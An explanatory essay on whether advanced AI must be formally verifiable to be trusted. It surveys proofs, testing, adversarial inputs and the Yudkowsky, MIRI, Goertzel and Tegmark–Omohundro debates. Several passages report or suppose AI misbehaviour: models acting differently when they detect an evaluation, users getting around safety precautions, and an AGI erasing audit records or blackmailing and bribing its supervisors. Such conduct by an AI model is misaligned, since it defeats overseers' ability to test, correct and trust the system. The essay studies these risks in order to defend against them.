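# Whether Advanced AI Behaviour Must Be Formally Predictable to Be Trusted

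## What it means to predict, prove and trust an AI system

AI safety researchers disagree about what would justify relying on a very capable AI system. Some want a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that the system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. Others doubt that anyone can produce such a proof for the systems that matter most. They argue that trust must rest on the evidence people already use to judge one another and most machines, such as tests, track records and some understanding of how they work. The disagreement is partly about mathematics and engineering and partly about words, because "predict" and "trust" each have several meanings that are easy to confuse.

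### Trained networks and written programs

A programmer writes a conventional program line by line, so if a tax program adds up the wrong column, someone can find the faulty line and change it. A neural network instead consists of a fairly simple sequence of arithmetic steps, repeated over many layers, and a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developers choose the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs on example data with the outputs the developers want, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, whatever the network can do is encoded in its weights, of which a large language model has billions, and usually no single weight can be read as a rule.

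Anyone who has the weights of such a network can compute its output for a given input, setting aside any randomness the developers add. But nobody has a short description of what it will do across all the inputs it might receive, and two kinds of failure make this a problem.

An adversarial input is one found by searching for a failure, and it is often almost identical to an input the system handles correctly. Altering a few pixels in a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, can change the label an image classifier gives it. Ordinary testing only samples the possible inputs, so it can miss the ones an adversary would find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

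Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use. It can occur without an adversary. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car builds up a good safety record, and human drivers get used to it and begin to drive more aggressively around it. The car has not changed, but its record comes from driving conditions that no longer exist. Testing can itself create such a difference. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly.

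### Three meanings of "predictable"

Calling an AI system predictable can mean that someone can say which action it will take next (behavioural prediction). It can also mean that someone can prove its actions will stay within a limit, even without knowing which actions it will take. Or it can mean that someone can forecast the result without knowing the steps that lead to it. A system can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another.

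Being able to predict a chess program's moves is different from expecting it to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to explain what he calls Vingean uncertainty. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found himself unable to write a convincing story about a mind greater than his own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, argues that if Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its move in every position, they could have played those moves themselves and matched its strength. They could not play that well, so they must have given up the ability to predict its every move when they built a superhuman player. They still knew how the program chose among moves, and they expected it to win.

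The designers could still predict the program's moves by running a second copy on an identical machine, which is why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that they lose the ability to predict "without machine aid". But running a copy shows only what the system does in one position at a time, and gives no general understanding. The argument also does not hold in very simple, closed domains. Anyone who knows perfect play at noughts and crosses can predict what a perfect program will do (up to a choice between equally good moves), because the program cannot play any better than they can.

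Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to argue that a forecast of a chess game's result need not be built up from guesses about individual moves. Suppose someone playing against Deep Blue gives a probability to each of its legal moves. If there are twenty and she has no idea which is best, she can honestly give each 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery using her probabilities. On any given turn, she gives the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has no such expectation about RandomBlue.

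Her surprise also points in opposite directions. Deep Blue plays a move *z* only if it estimates a higher chance of winning from *z* than from every alternative, including the move she thought strongest. So when it plays something she considered unlikely, she should suspect that *z* is better than she realised. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Her forecast of the result therefore draws on something that her move-by-move probabilities leave out, namely how Deep Blue selects its moves. (A reasoner with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play to its end and would have no such gap. People have to live with it.)

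People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. His confidence depends on believing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets. One reader commented that this is not strange, since every control system works this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for months ahead without knowing when the heating will switch on.

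The reply seems right, and it helps to make the problem less serious. People rely every day on things whose individual actions they cannot predict, so being unable to predict a system's behaviour is not in itself a reason to distrust it. With a trained network, the harder part is knowing what its goal is. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its criterion for choosing moves, and whoever sets a thermostat picks the temperature, but nobody writes a neural network's goals into its weights. Dalrymple and colleagues list among the central worries about advanced AI that a system may fail to adopt the intended goal even when its developers specified that goal correctly. A forecast that a highly capable system will achieve its goal gives little reassurance to people who are unsure what that goal is.

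A forecast of the result also leaves out how it is reached. The friend may well reach the airport by running two red lights. Limits on behaviour address this, and a limit can hold even when nobody knows what the actions will be. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice facing a powerful chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board. The novice does know, however, that the program will not reach out and knock the board over.

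Some limits of this sort can be proved. Suppose that a chess program begins each turn with a short routine that lists the legal moves, and that it can return only a move from the list. Proving that the routine lists only legal moves then proves that the program never plays an illegal one. The proof does not depend on how the program ranks the moves, so it holds for a beginner's program as well as for a world champion, and it does not show who will win. Researchers' demand that advanced AI be formally predictable is worth discussing when it means proving a limit on what the system does while leaving its particular choices open.

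### The form of a guarantee

Most formal guarantees share one pattern. For every input *x* that meets assumptions *A*, the system's output meets property *P*. If *f* stands for the function that the system computes, so that *f*(*x*) is its output on *x*, the pattern is

$$\forall x:\; A(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)).$$

In the chess case, *A* requires that *x* be a legal position with at least one legal move, and *P* requires that *f*(*x*) be a legal move in that position.

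A guarantee differs from a test, however large, because it covers every input that satisfies *A*. A thousand test games can show only that the program played legally in those games, while a proof also covers games nobody has played. Unlike testing, a proof also rules out any adversarial input that satisfies *A* and causes a failure. It protects only partly against distribution shift, because the guarantee still holds for new inputs that satisfy *A* but doesn't cover those that fall outside it.

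A guarantee about what happens outside the computer requires a specification, a proof about the system and, in most cases, a world model.

The specification is the exact written statement of the property to be proved, and someone has to write it before any proving can start. Even for ordinary software, the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. The rules of chess are easy to state exactly, but "Never take an action that harms a person" is harder because it requires formal definitions of harm and of what it means for an action to cause something.

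The proof has to connect the specification to the system's actual code or weights. Formal verification is the set of mostly automated methods for producing and checking such proofs. A small, well-understood program can check each step, so nobody has to trust whoever found the proof, and an AI system may do the searching. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These results concern conventional software and do not establish anything about how Claude itself, a trained network, will behave.

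The world model is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts and of what its actions cause. The formula above relates inputs to outputs, and for some purposes that is enough. A proof can establish that a controller never sends a motor more than a set voltage without describing anything beyond the controller. But people mostly care about outcomes, such as whether the machine attached to the motor injures someone. If *W*(*x*, *a*) stands for what the model predicts will follow from action *a* in situation *x*, the guarantee becomes

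$$\forall x:\; A(x) \Rightarrow P(W(x, f(x))),$$

where *P* is now a property of outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues build their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" from these same parts, and they also accept weaker results, such as a proved upper bound on the probability of a violation.

People can still be harmed even if a proof is flawless. The system may meet an input that violates *A*, *P* may omit a harm that nobody thought of, or *W* may be wrong about the world. Better proof tools do not remove these risks. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

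### Trust and justified trust

To trust a system is to rely on it, by acting on its outputs or letting it act without checking each step. Whether that trust is justified depends on the evidence people have, and they can trust a system without good evidence or distrust it despite good evidence. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A traveller in 1875 may have stepped onto a bridge as confidently as anyone does today, but with far weaker grounds for that confidence.

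How much justification people need to trust a system depends on what they stand to lose. If a spam filter makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 decisions, a legitimate email occasionally goes missing. At the same error rate, a controller that makes one decision a minute for an electricity grid would make a serious mistake about once a week. Regulators already hold aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices to much stricter standards than most products. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems that could do comparable harm should face standards at least as strict, and that developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

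One can accept all of this and still doubt that the evidence must be a proof. Bridges became safe through better theory, without a formal guarantee for each bridge. Engineers in many industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include proofs, test results, operating records and informal reasoning, meaning arguments from experience, mechanism or analogy that nobody has fully written out as mathematics.

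### A short chronology

The debate grew out of writings on "Friendly AI" in the 2000s. Yudkowsky was warning about advanced AI by 2001, and in *Belief in Intelligence* he named Friendly AI as his specialty and hoped for "especially precise abstract knowledge" of it. Between 2010 and 2013, supporters and critics of that work disputed whether an advanced system needed a proof of safety, and an exchange in 2019 returned to the question of how anyone could be confident in such a system without one. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed provably safe systems in 2023. The paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues followed in 2024. That year Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a programme whose aims included building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then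 directed the programme, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so paying teams to develop specialised ones no longer made sense. By May 2026 his successor, Ammann, judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme had turned to verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. The leading developers release their models on grounds other than proof. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), published after the company had held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, describes a process of safety cases, stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and several layers of safeguards, so that if one fails the others may still prevent harm.

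## The argument that only proof is enough

People who demand proof usually give some weight to tests and track records, but they argue that a very capable AI system could fail in ways that make such evidence much too weak. The system might alter itself so many times that even a tiny chance of error in each change makes an error almost certain overall. An enemy might search for the one situation in which its safeguards fail. The damage might also be permanent. These claims all have some force, but the demand for proof depends on further steps in the argument, which critics have disputed since 2010.

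### Small chances that add up

The point about accumulating errors comes from a dispute over what the Singularity Institute, a research group Yudkowsky co-founded, should work on. The institute wanted a mathematical theory of Friendly AI before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the range of human abilities. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Fox and Sotala (2013) expected teams with messier methods to build AGI first, so they wanted somebody to develop imperfect safety measures for messy systems.

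Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never been after perfect safety. He had in mind an AI that rewrites its own code, each version producing the next, perhaps a billion times over. If every rewrite carries its own independent chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chances accumulate until failure is almost certain. Let *p* be the chance that a single rewrite goes wrong and *N* the number of rewrites. Then

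$$P(\text{failure}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

When *p* is small, the chance of getting through all *N* rewrites is close to e raised to the power −*pN*. With one error in a million rewrites (*p* = 10⁻⁶) and *N* = 10⁹, that chance is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require *p* to be about 10⁻¹¹, or one error in a hundred billion. Nobody could establish that rate by testing alone, because 95% confidence would take about 300 billion rewrites without a failure.

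A proof could help because it changes how the risks combine. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), which the institute published after renaming itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints a remark that Yudkowsky made in 2005. If the axioms are consistent, he wrote, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. Suppose that every rewrite comes with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the system's goals. A billion rewrites then share a single risk, namely that something is wrong with the axioms, the specification or the checker. If that risk is 5%, it stays at 5% however many rewrites follow. (Whether a system can prove such things about its own successors is a hard question in logic.)

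The calculation assumes that the risk per rewrite never falls, that the risks are independent, and that nobody repairs the failures. If the first rewrite has a 0.5% chance of going wrong and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total risk stays below 1% however many rewrites follow. If the whole danger lies in one early design decision with a 10% chance of being unsound, the total risk stays at 10%. Repair helps less than one might expect, because catching and reversing 99% of the bad rewrites in the original example would still leave about ten uncorrected failures on average, with roughly a one in 22,000 chance of having none.

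Yudkowsky is right that nobody should accept an independent risk a billion times over. But he has not shown that proof is the only way to avoid this, although he said in 2013 that he had not thought of another.

Today's developers, by contrast, mostly replace a model with a successor that they train and then compare with the old one, so *N* is in the dozens at most. If each generation had a 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one over fifty generations would be about 39%. A chance of one in 5,000 per generation would keep it to 1%. The failures are not independent, because successive models share training methods, data and the blind spots of the people who make them. This makes the total risk grow more slowly, but it also means that an unnoticed flaw can persist from one generation to the next. Developers can correct some failures by withdrawing a bad model and going back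 to its predecessor, but only while they can recognise a bad model, which gets harder if models behave differently when they detect a test.

Retraining also makes Yudkowsky's remedy harder to apply. He thought self-modification might be open to proof because a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment where a program can make exact changes to itself. A training run instead adjusts billions of weights to fit data, and no one could prove how those adjustments would affect the system's goals.

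### An enemy who looks for the exception

A low failure rate is an average over some set of cases, and an attacker does not choose cases at random. Suppose a safeguard fails on one input in a billion. An ordinary user will almost certainly never encounter one of these failures. An attacker who guesses blindly at a million inputs a second will find one in about seventeen minutes on average, and an attacker who learns from near misses will find one sooner.

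Tegmark and Omohundro build their case on this difference in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro is a computer scientist who has written about the dangers of goal-seeking AI since 2008. They cite Wolf and colleagues, who argue that if training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, an attacker can still find a prompt that brings it out. Attackers may also be able to search for such prompts in private. When Meta gave academic researchers access to one of its language models, somebody leaked the weights within a week, and anyone could then run the model on their own machine.

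Proponents of this view also worry that an intelligent opponent can manufacture reassuring evidence or manipulate the people who assess it, so a system may itself have caused people to believe it is safe. A valid proof does not have this weakness, because nobody, however clever, can make a false conclusion follow from true premises.

Tegmark and Omohundro then claim, more boldly, that a system without a proof of safety *must* have a flaw. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that since even the largest computer has finitely many states, a safety property with no proof must have some violation, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

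For a fixed program on a finite machine, the conclusion is correct, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. In principle, someone could list every state the machine can reach. If no unsafe state appears on the list, the list is a proof of safety, and if one does appear, the machine has a flaw. But the list may be far too long for anyone to write, so a system can be safe without anyone ever finding the proof.

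By the same reasoning, a flaw can exist without any attacker ever finding it. Modern encryption relies on this. Someone who was never given a 128-bit key could still guess it and read the message, but an attacker testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Even schemes that cryptographers call "provably secure" depend on this kind of difficulty. MIRI cites a 1979 encryption system whose inventor, Michael Rabin, proved that breaking it requires factoring a very large number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People rely on its difficulty because many capable mathematicians have looked for a fast method and failed to find one.

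The adversary argument therefore shows that people need good reason to think an attacker cannot find the failures. One such reason is a proof that there are none. Another, which cryptographers have, is that decades of attacks on a clearly stated problem have not succeeded. Neural networks have nothing comparable so far, and users quickly got around ChatGPT's precautions, which suggests that the failures in such systems are plentiful and fairly easy to find.

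### Failures that allow no second attempt

The demand for proof is most persuasive where people could not learn from a failure and try again, as engineers can after a bridge collapses. Tegmark and Omohundro think that when the alternative might be human extinction, people need extremely good grounds for expecting the world to be safe, and that it is not enough for it merely to turn out that way.

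Permanent failure also makes the other two problems worse, because it rules out repairs that might have stopped small risks from accumulating and means that an attacker has to succeed only once. This shows how much confidence people need, but not where that confidence should come from. If a proof has a 5% chance of resting on a mistaken specification or a false assumption about the world, people who rely on it run at least a 5% risk of disaster, however good the mathematics is.

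MIRI accepted in its 2013 article that nobody can be completely certain that a specification captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof contains no mistake. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that an attacker could easily break it. The four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed, the sort of mistake that machine checking is meant to catch. A cryptography researcher commenting on Fox and Sotala's post described a similar case, in which a theorem in a major journal turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it.

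MIRI concluded that, all else being equal, proofs give more confidence than is otherwise possible, and that they complement testing. This modest claim is hard to dispute. The same article also includes the slogan that a Friendly AI proved correct "might work", but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The article's evidence supports only the first half of the slogan. The second half needs a separate argument that every approach short of proof will fail, and MIRI's critics had been asking for one for three years.

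### What would "provably" mean?

Ben Goertzel, who leads the open-source AGI project OpenCog, once held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. By 2010, some of the institute's supporters were commenting on his blog that they hoped his work would fail, because they believed its success would kill everyone. He replied with an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (Goertzel, 2010), in which he gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

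Goertzel said he could not find a clear argument for the claim, so he put one together himself. In this argument, a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so an AI whose values were only roughly human might soon drift into disregarding them. An AGI might also go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself so fast that nobody could stop it. If a hard takeoff began from a design without a proof, it would probably end badly. Goertzel found the point about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He argued that human values have changed a great deal over history and seem fairly robust. He also expected a hard takeoff only after some system had plainly reached the level of a very intelligent human, which would take a while and be visible to everyone.

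He then asked what "provably" was supposed to mean. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only together with assumptions, so perhaps a provably safe AGI is one whose safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that "some responsible party" finds reasonable. He suggested, not very seriously, that this party could be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the institute itself. Physicists may also revise the laws that the proof relies on, and "Friendliness" may be too vague to turn into an exact goal. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would have to be unpredictable to some degree.

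His question about the responsible party is the strongest of these points. Somebody has to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, and they will do it by informal reasoning. Requiring a proof leaves people less to judge in this way, which may be very valuable, but it cannot remove the need for judgement. The worry about physics seems weaker. Einstein's revision of Newton did not make bridges unsafe, because the old theory remained accurate for objects of that size and speed. The strength of the point about unpredictability depends on what someone wants to prove. As the chess example showed, a program's moves can be unpredictable and still provably legal. Goertzel's doubt is more serious when applied to his own question, which was whether anyone could prove that a system would never stray far from its original goal. The only design he could offer as a possible route to such a proof was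 his own GOLEM, which needed far too much computing power to be practical.

Goertzel wanted researchers to build early, limited systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and develop a theory of AI ethics by studying how these systems behaved. That plan would be reckless if a hard takeoff could begin from one of them. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how suddenly AI would become dangerous, and neither side could prove its view.

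Two years later, Goertzel raised the matter with the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He recalled a class in which he had asked Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, why an AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. She answered that a random mind would almost never be friendly. When he objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, she said the risk was still not zero and people should be careful. He thought others at the institute had retreated in the same way. He asked the institute to repudiate the claim, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition.

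Muehlhauser largely conceded the point. He said that the claim was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise the arguments. An unpublished argument may still be a good one. The following year, Yudkowsky's comment on accumulating errors supplied part of the missing argument, although it applies only to systems that are rewritten a very large number of times.

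### Ten per cent against sixteen

Fox and Sotala treated the question as a choice between two bets. In their example, work on a mathematical theory has a 10% chance of success, which would bring complete safety, so the overall chance of safety is 0.10 × 1 = 10%. Work on imperfect measures has a 40% chance of success, but success would bring only a 40% chance of safety, so the overall chance is 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%. On those numbers they preferred to work on imperfect measures, though they also wanted people to pursue both at once.

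Yudkowsky did not object to the multiplication. He said he had seen many ideas that seemed to their inventors to have a 40% chance of working, and that he knew their real chance was zero. He argued that people who are content with 40% never think through the details far enough to find the design's fatal flaw.

The choice between the plans depends on how likely Yudkowsky is to be right that imperfect measures achieve nothing. If that probability is *q*, the second plan is worth 16% × (1 − *q*), which is more than the mathematical theory's 10% only if *q* is below 37.5%. Fox and Sotala remarked that when people say "99%" on the basis of intuition, they should say "70%". But even at *q* = 70%, the imperfect measures are worth only 4.8%, so the theory is still the better bet, contrary to Fox and Sotala's preference. The 10% for the theory was also a guess, however. If its real chance were 3%,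 the imperfect measures would be the better bet at any *q* below about 81%.

The result therefore depends on whether "near zero" is justified. Yudkowsky's best reason for it is that errors accumulate, and the two sides disagreed about this less than it appeared. Fox and Sotala had already granted that if the first AGI was bound to improve itself explosively, a pure-theory approach was the only option, however poor its chances, but they thought nobody knew that it was. If there are only a few dozen generations and people check each one, accumulated error does not bring a 40% estimate anywhere near zero.

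His other reason was that he had examined many proposals and found them hopeless. This is some evidence, since inventors tend to miss the flaws in their own designs, and cryptographers assume that outsiders should try to break a new scheme. But others can't easily check his judgment of proposals he rejected in private. Later in 2013 he was more cautious, saying in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that he knew of no technique that could make a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" Friendly. He added that such a technique was possible, but he wasn't counting on it. Not knowing of a method is a good reason to worry about relying on one, but it falls well short of showing that the chance is zero. At the time, nobody had a provably safe design either.

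The commenters also argued about whether several imperfect safeguards could make up for one another. If three safeguards each stop 90% of failures independently, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three, but if they share a weakness, as many as one in ten could. One participant expected a superhuman AI to find a weakness common to every safeguard. Yudkowsky allowed that an automatic alarm might reveal a bad design early enough for its makers to abandon it, but he thought it suicidal to keep patching the design until the alarm stopped.

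He has not softened his conclusion since. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead one to expect. They are not neutral, since they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Goertzel, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), repeats his objection from fifteen years earlier. He agrees that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but denies that this makes extinction almost certain. These exchanges don't justify an estimate near zero for every method short of proof, but they do give good reasons to suspect that the inventor of any such method has overestimated it.

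### Proof-carrying systems and a proposed ban

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to meet this demand mainly through proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. People would write the specification, with AI helping them notice what they had left out. An AI would then write the program and the proof. Nobody would need to understand either, because a checker of about 300 lines, short enough for people to read, could confirm the proof. Secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs.

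They apply this to a terrorist who uses AI to make a deadly virus. The AI that designs molecules would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off to spread the virus. To get past these safeguards, an attacker would have to do something mathematically impossible or tamper with the hardware. But the example also shows how hard the specifications would be to write, since nobody has an exact definition of a molecule that is safe for humans. The authors suggest starting with properties that are easier to state, such as requiring that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

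Later work has supported that part of the plan. Anthropic's work on open-source libraries is one sign that AI is making it easier to produce proofs about ordinary software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, concludes that formal verification cannot eliminate every risk but could secure a large share of the vulnerable components around AI systems. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that verified code is already used in cryptography, operating-system kernels and compilers, but is still rare in production software generally.

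In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk he gave soon after the paper, Tegmark argued that AGI without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug when nobody can say what percentage of patients will suffer side effects. The comparison supports the weaker of these standards, because drug companies run trials to estimate how often things go wrong rather than proving theorems about their products. He and Omohundro consider that kind of statistical evidence inadequate for AGI. They would reply that a drug does not seek out patients to harm. This difference matters because regulators can learn little from a failure rate measured on ordinary users about what a determined attacker could do.

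A ban of this kind would work as a moratorium until someone could calculate the bounds. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro themselves hoped researchers would work on how to prove that a program's chance of causing an undesirable outcome stays below a set limit.

Omohundro has since concentrated on checking what AI systems do. In *Regulating AGI* (2025), he expects AGI by about 2030 and thinks the threat of lawsuits will not control it, because an AGI could erase audit records and hide where it came from. He does not trust human supervisors either, because they are too slow and an AGI could blackmail or bribe them. He would surround an untrusted model with software that checks each proposed action against formal rules before carrying it out. This avoids having to prove anything about the inside of a neural network. People would still have to write the rules, and he admits that formalising the necessary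 parts of physics, engineering and economics would take an enormous effort.

In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that developers should not deploy their most powerful networks. Instead, they should use them to discover new algorithms and then have AI rewrite those algorithms as verified code, a process he calls vericoding. In an early demonstration, he and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as a short program, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers far outside the training data.

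A program that adds numbers is far simpler than one that runs a power grid, but the tools for proving programs correct have improved. When people supplied the program and an AI had only to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When people supplied only the specification and the AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, three languages that support such proofs. The significance of these figures depends on the tasks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) presents a larger set of tasks and notes that many examples in earlier collections were single functions, and that the specification sometimes simply repeated the algorithm. A failed attempt at least does no harm here, because the checker rejects it.

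It is harder to say how much of a network's knowledge anyone could rewrite in this way. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows as networks become more intelligent, so that a system close to superintelligence would be very good at turning what it knows into code. He has not shown this, and in a 2026 lecture on *Neural network interpretability* he describes getting networks to export their own knowledge as the ultimate challenge for the field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a line of research but notes that it reduces a system's capabilities if the system can write down only some of what it knows. A physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket could probably program a computer to do it, but she could not write down how she recognises her mother's face. If networks are like her in this respect, a rule that allowed only verified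 code would exclude abilities such as recognising faces.

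## Recognising things without defining them

People can recognise faces, chairs, cats and trees without being able to say how. Nobody has written down a list of conditions that every chair meets and nothing else does, yet people seldom disagree about what is a chair. Image classifiers can also label photographs of chairs correctly, although no programmer gave them a definition. Some people infer that advanced AI might be able to recognise harm without a definition of it, and so may not need the written specification on which a formal guarantee depends.

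People use this analogy to argue for two conclusions. One is that a machine could learn from examples which actions are harmful, and avoid them. The other is that people could learn to recognise a trustworthy AI system, as they recognise a trustworthy colleague, without being able to say what makes it trustworthy. Either could be true without the other. For example, a machine might recognise harm very well while its makers had no reliable way to tell.

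### Why definitions run out

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. In the passage, reproduced in Topological Media Lab's *Aphorism 65-69*, he tells readers to look rather than assume that there must be something. He expects them to find only overlapping similarities, like those in a family whose members may share a build, an eye colour or a way of walking without any one feature appearing in all of them. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, thinks the comparison with families is misconceived and wants to drop it, but he does not deny that various similarities are all that unites games, which is the only claim the analogy with AI depends on.

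Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, starts *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that we can recognise a familiar face among a million others without being able to say how. There may still be a rule by which people recognise faces, and somebody who studied the brain closely enough might find it. If Wittgenstein is right about games, there may be no short rule for identifying them.

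John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and spent his career trying to build it out of mathematical logic, concluded that most everyday concepts cannot be defined exactly. His paper *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* calls a concept approximate if it has no complete "if and only if" definition. Mount Everest is an example, because nobody can say of every rock whether it belongs to the mountain. Yet it is definitely true that people climbed Everest in 1953, because that does not depend on the doubtful rocks.

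He makes the same point about harm. Swatting a mosquito harms it, and finding bare skin to bite helps it, although nobody has a precise idea of what harming a mosquito means. But he thinks an individual mosquito's welfare can't be defined at all over a year, and neither can a person's wealth over 10,000 years. This suggests that "harm" may be clear enough for actions with quick, local effects but have no settled meaning for actions whose effects spread over centuries. A very capable AI system might choose among actions of both kinds.

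McCarthy thinks a concept can be approximate in two ways. A child who can barely tell lemons from other yellow fruit can improve by learning more, because lemons are a real species with facts to discover, such as their DNA. Studying the tax code clarifies taxable income only up to a point. Beyond that, there is no true notion of taxable income for economists to discover, and the courts have to refine the concept by deciding cases. Harm seems to be a mixture of the two kinds. More data would help a machine judge whether a chemical damages the liver, but it might not help the machine judge whether publishing an old photograph harms the person in it, because the answer may depend on decisions that people have yet to make.

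McCarthy also argues that the trouble often comes from a lack of information about particular situations, so it would affect computers however powerful they were. A faster machine would still lack the information needed to determine which rocks belong to Everest.

### A guarantee that needs no definition

Mathematics can still provide guarantees when a system learns from examples instead of definitions. The theory of when such learning works is well developed. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and it later became known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

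Zhang (2019), in *The PAC learning model*, explains it with a program that has to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Someone draws *m* pictures at random from some source and labels them. The program has a fixed list *H* of possible classifiers, and at least one of them makes no mistakes on pictures from that source. The program searches the list for a classifier that agrees with all *m* labels and adopts it. This classifier may still get new pictures wrong. Let ε be the highest error rate that its users will accept on new pictures from the same source, and let δ be the risk they will accept that an unlucky sample leaves them with something worse. If |*H*| is the number of classifiers on the list, it is enough to have

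$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit this result to Blumer and colleagues, who published it in 1987.

A classifier with an error rate above ε labels a random picture correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it matches all *m* labels with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The list contains at most |*H*| such classifiers, so the chance that any of them matches every label is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

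Suppose the list contains 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers, or about 10³⁰, and ε and δ are both 0.01. The natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69.3 and that of 100 is about 4.6, so the program needs (69.3 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 7,400 examples. With that many examples, a given bad classifier has a chance below 8 × 10⁻³³ of agreeing with all the labels, so even if there are 10³⁰ of them, the chance of a bad result is only about 1%. Doubling the length of the list adds only about 70 examples.

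This is a formal guarantee because it is proved from stated assumptions, and nobody has to define a cat because the labels replace the specification. But the guarantee is only that the classifier will mostly agree with the people who supplied the labels. If they all overlook some kind of harm, the classifier will learn to overlook it too.

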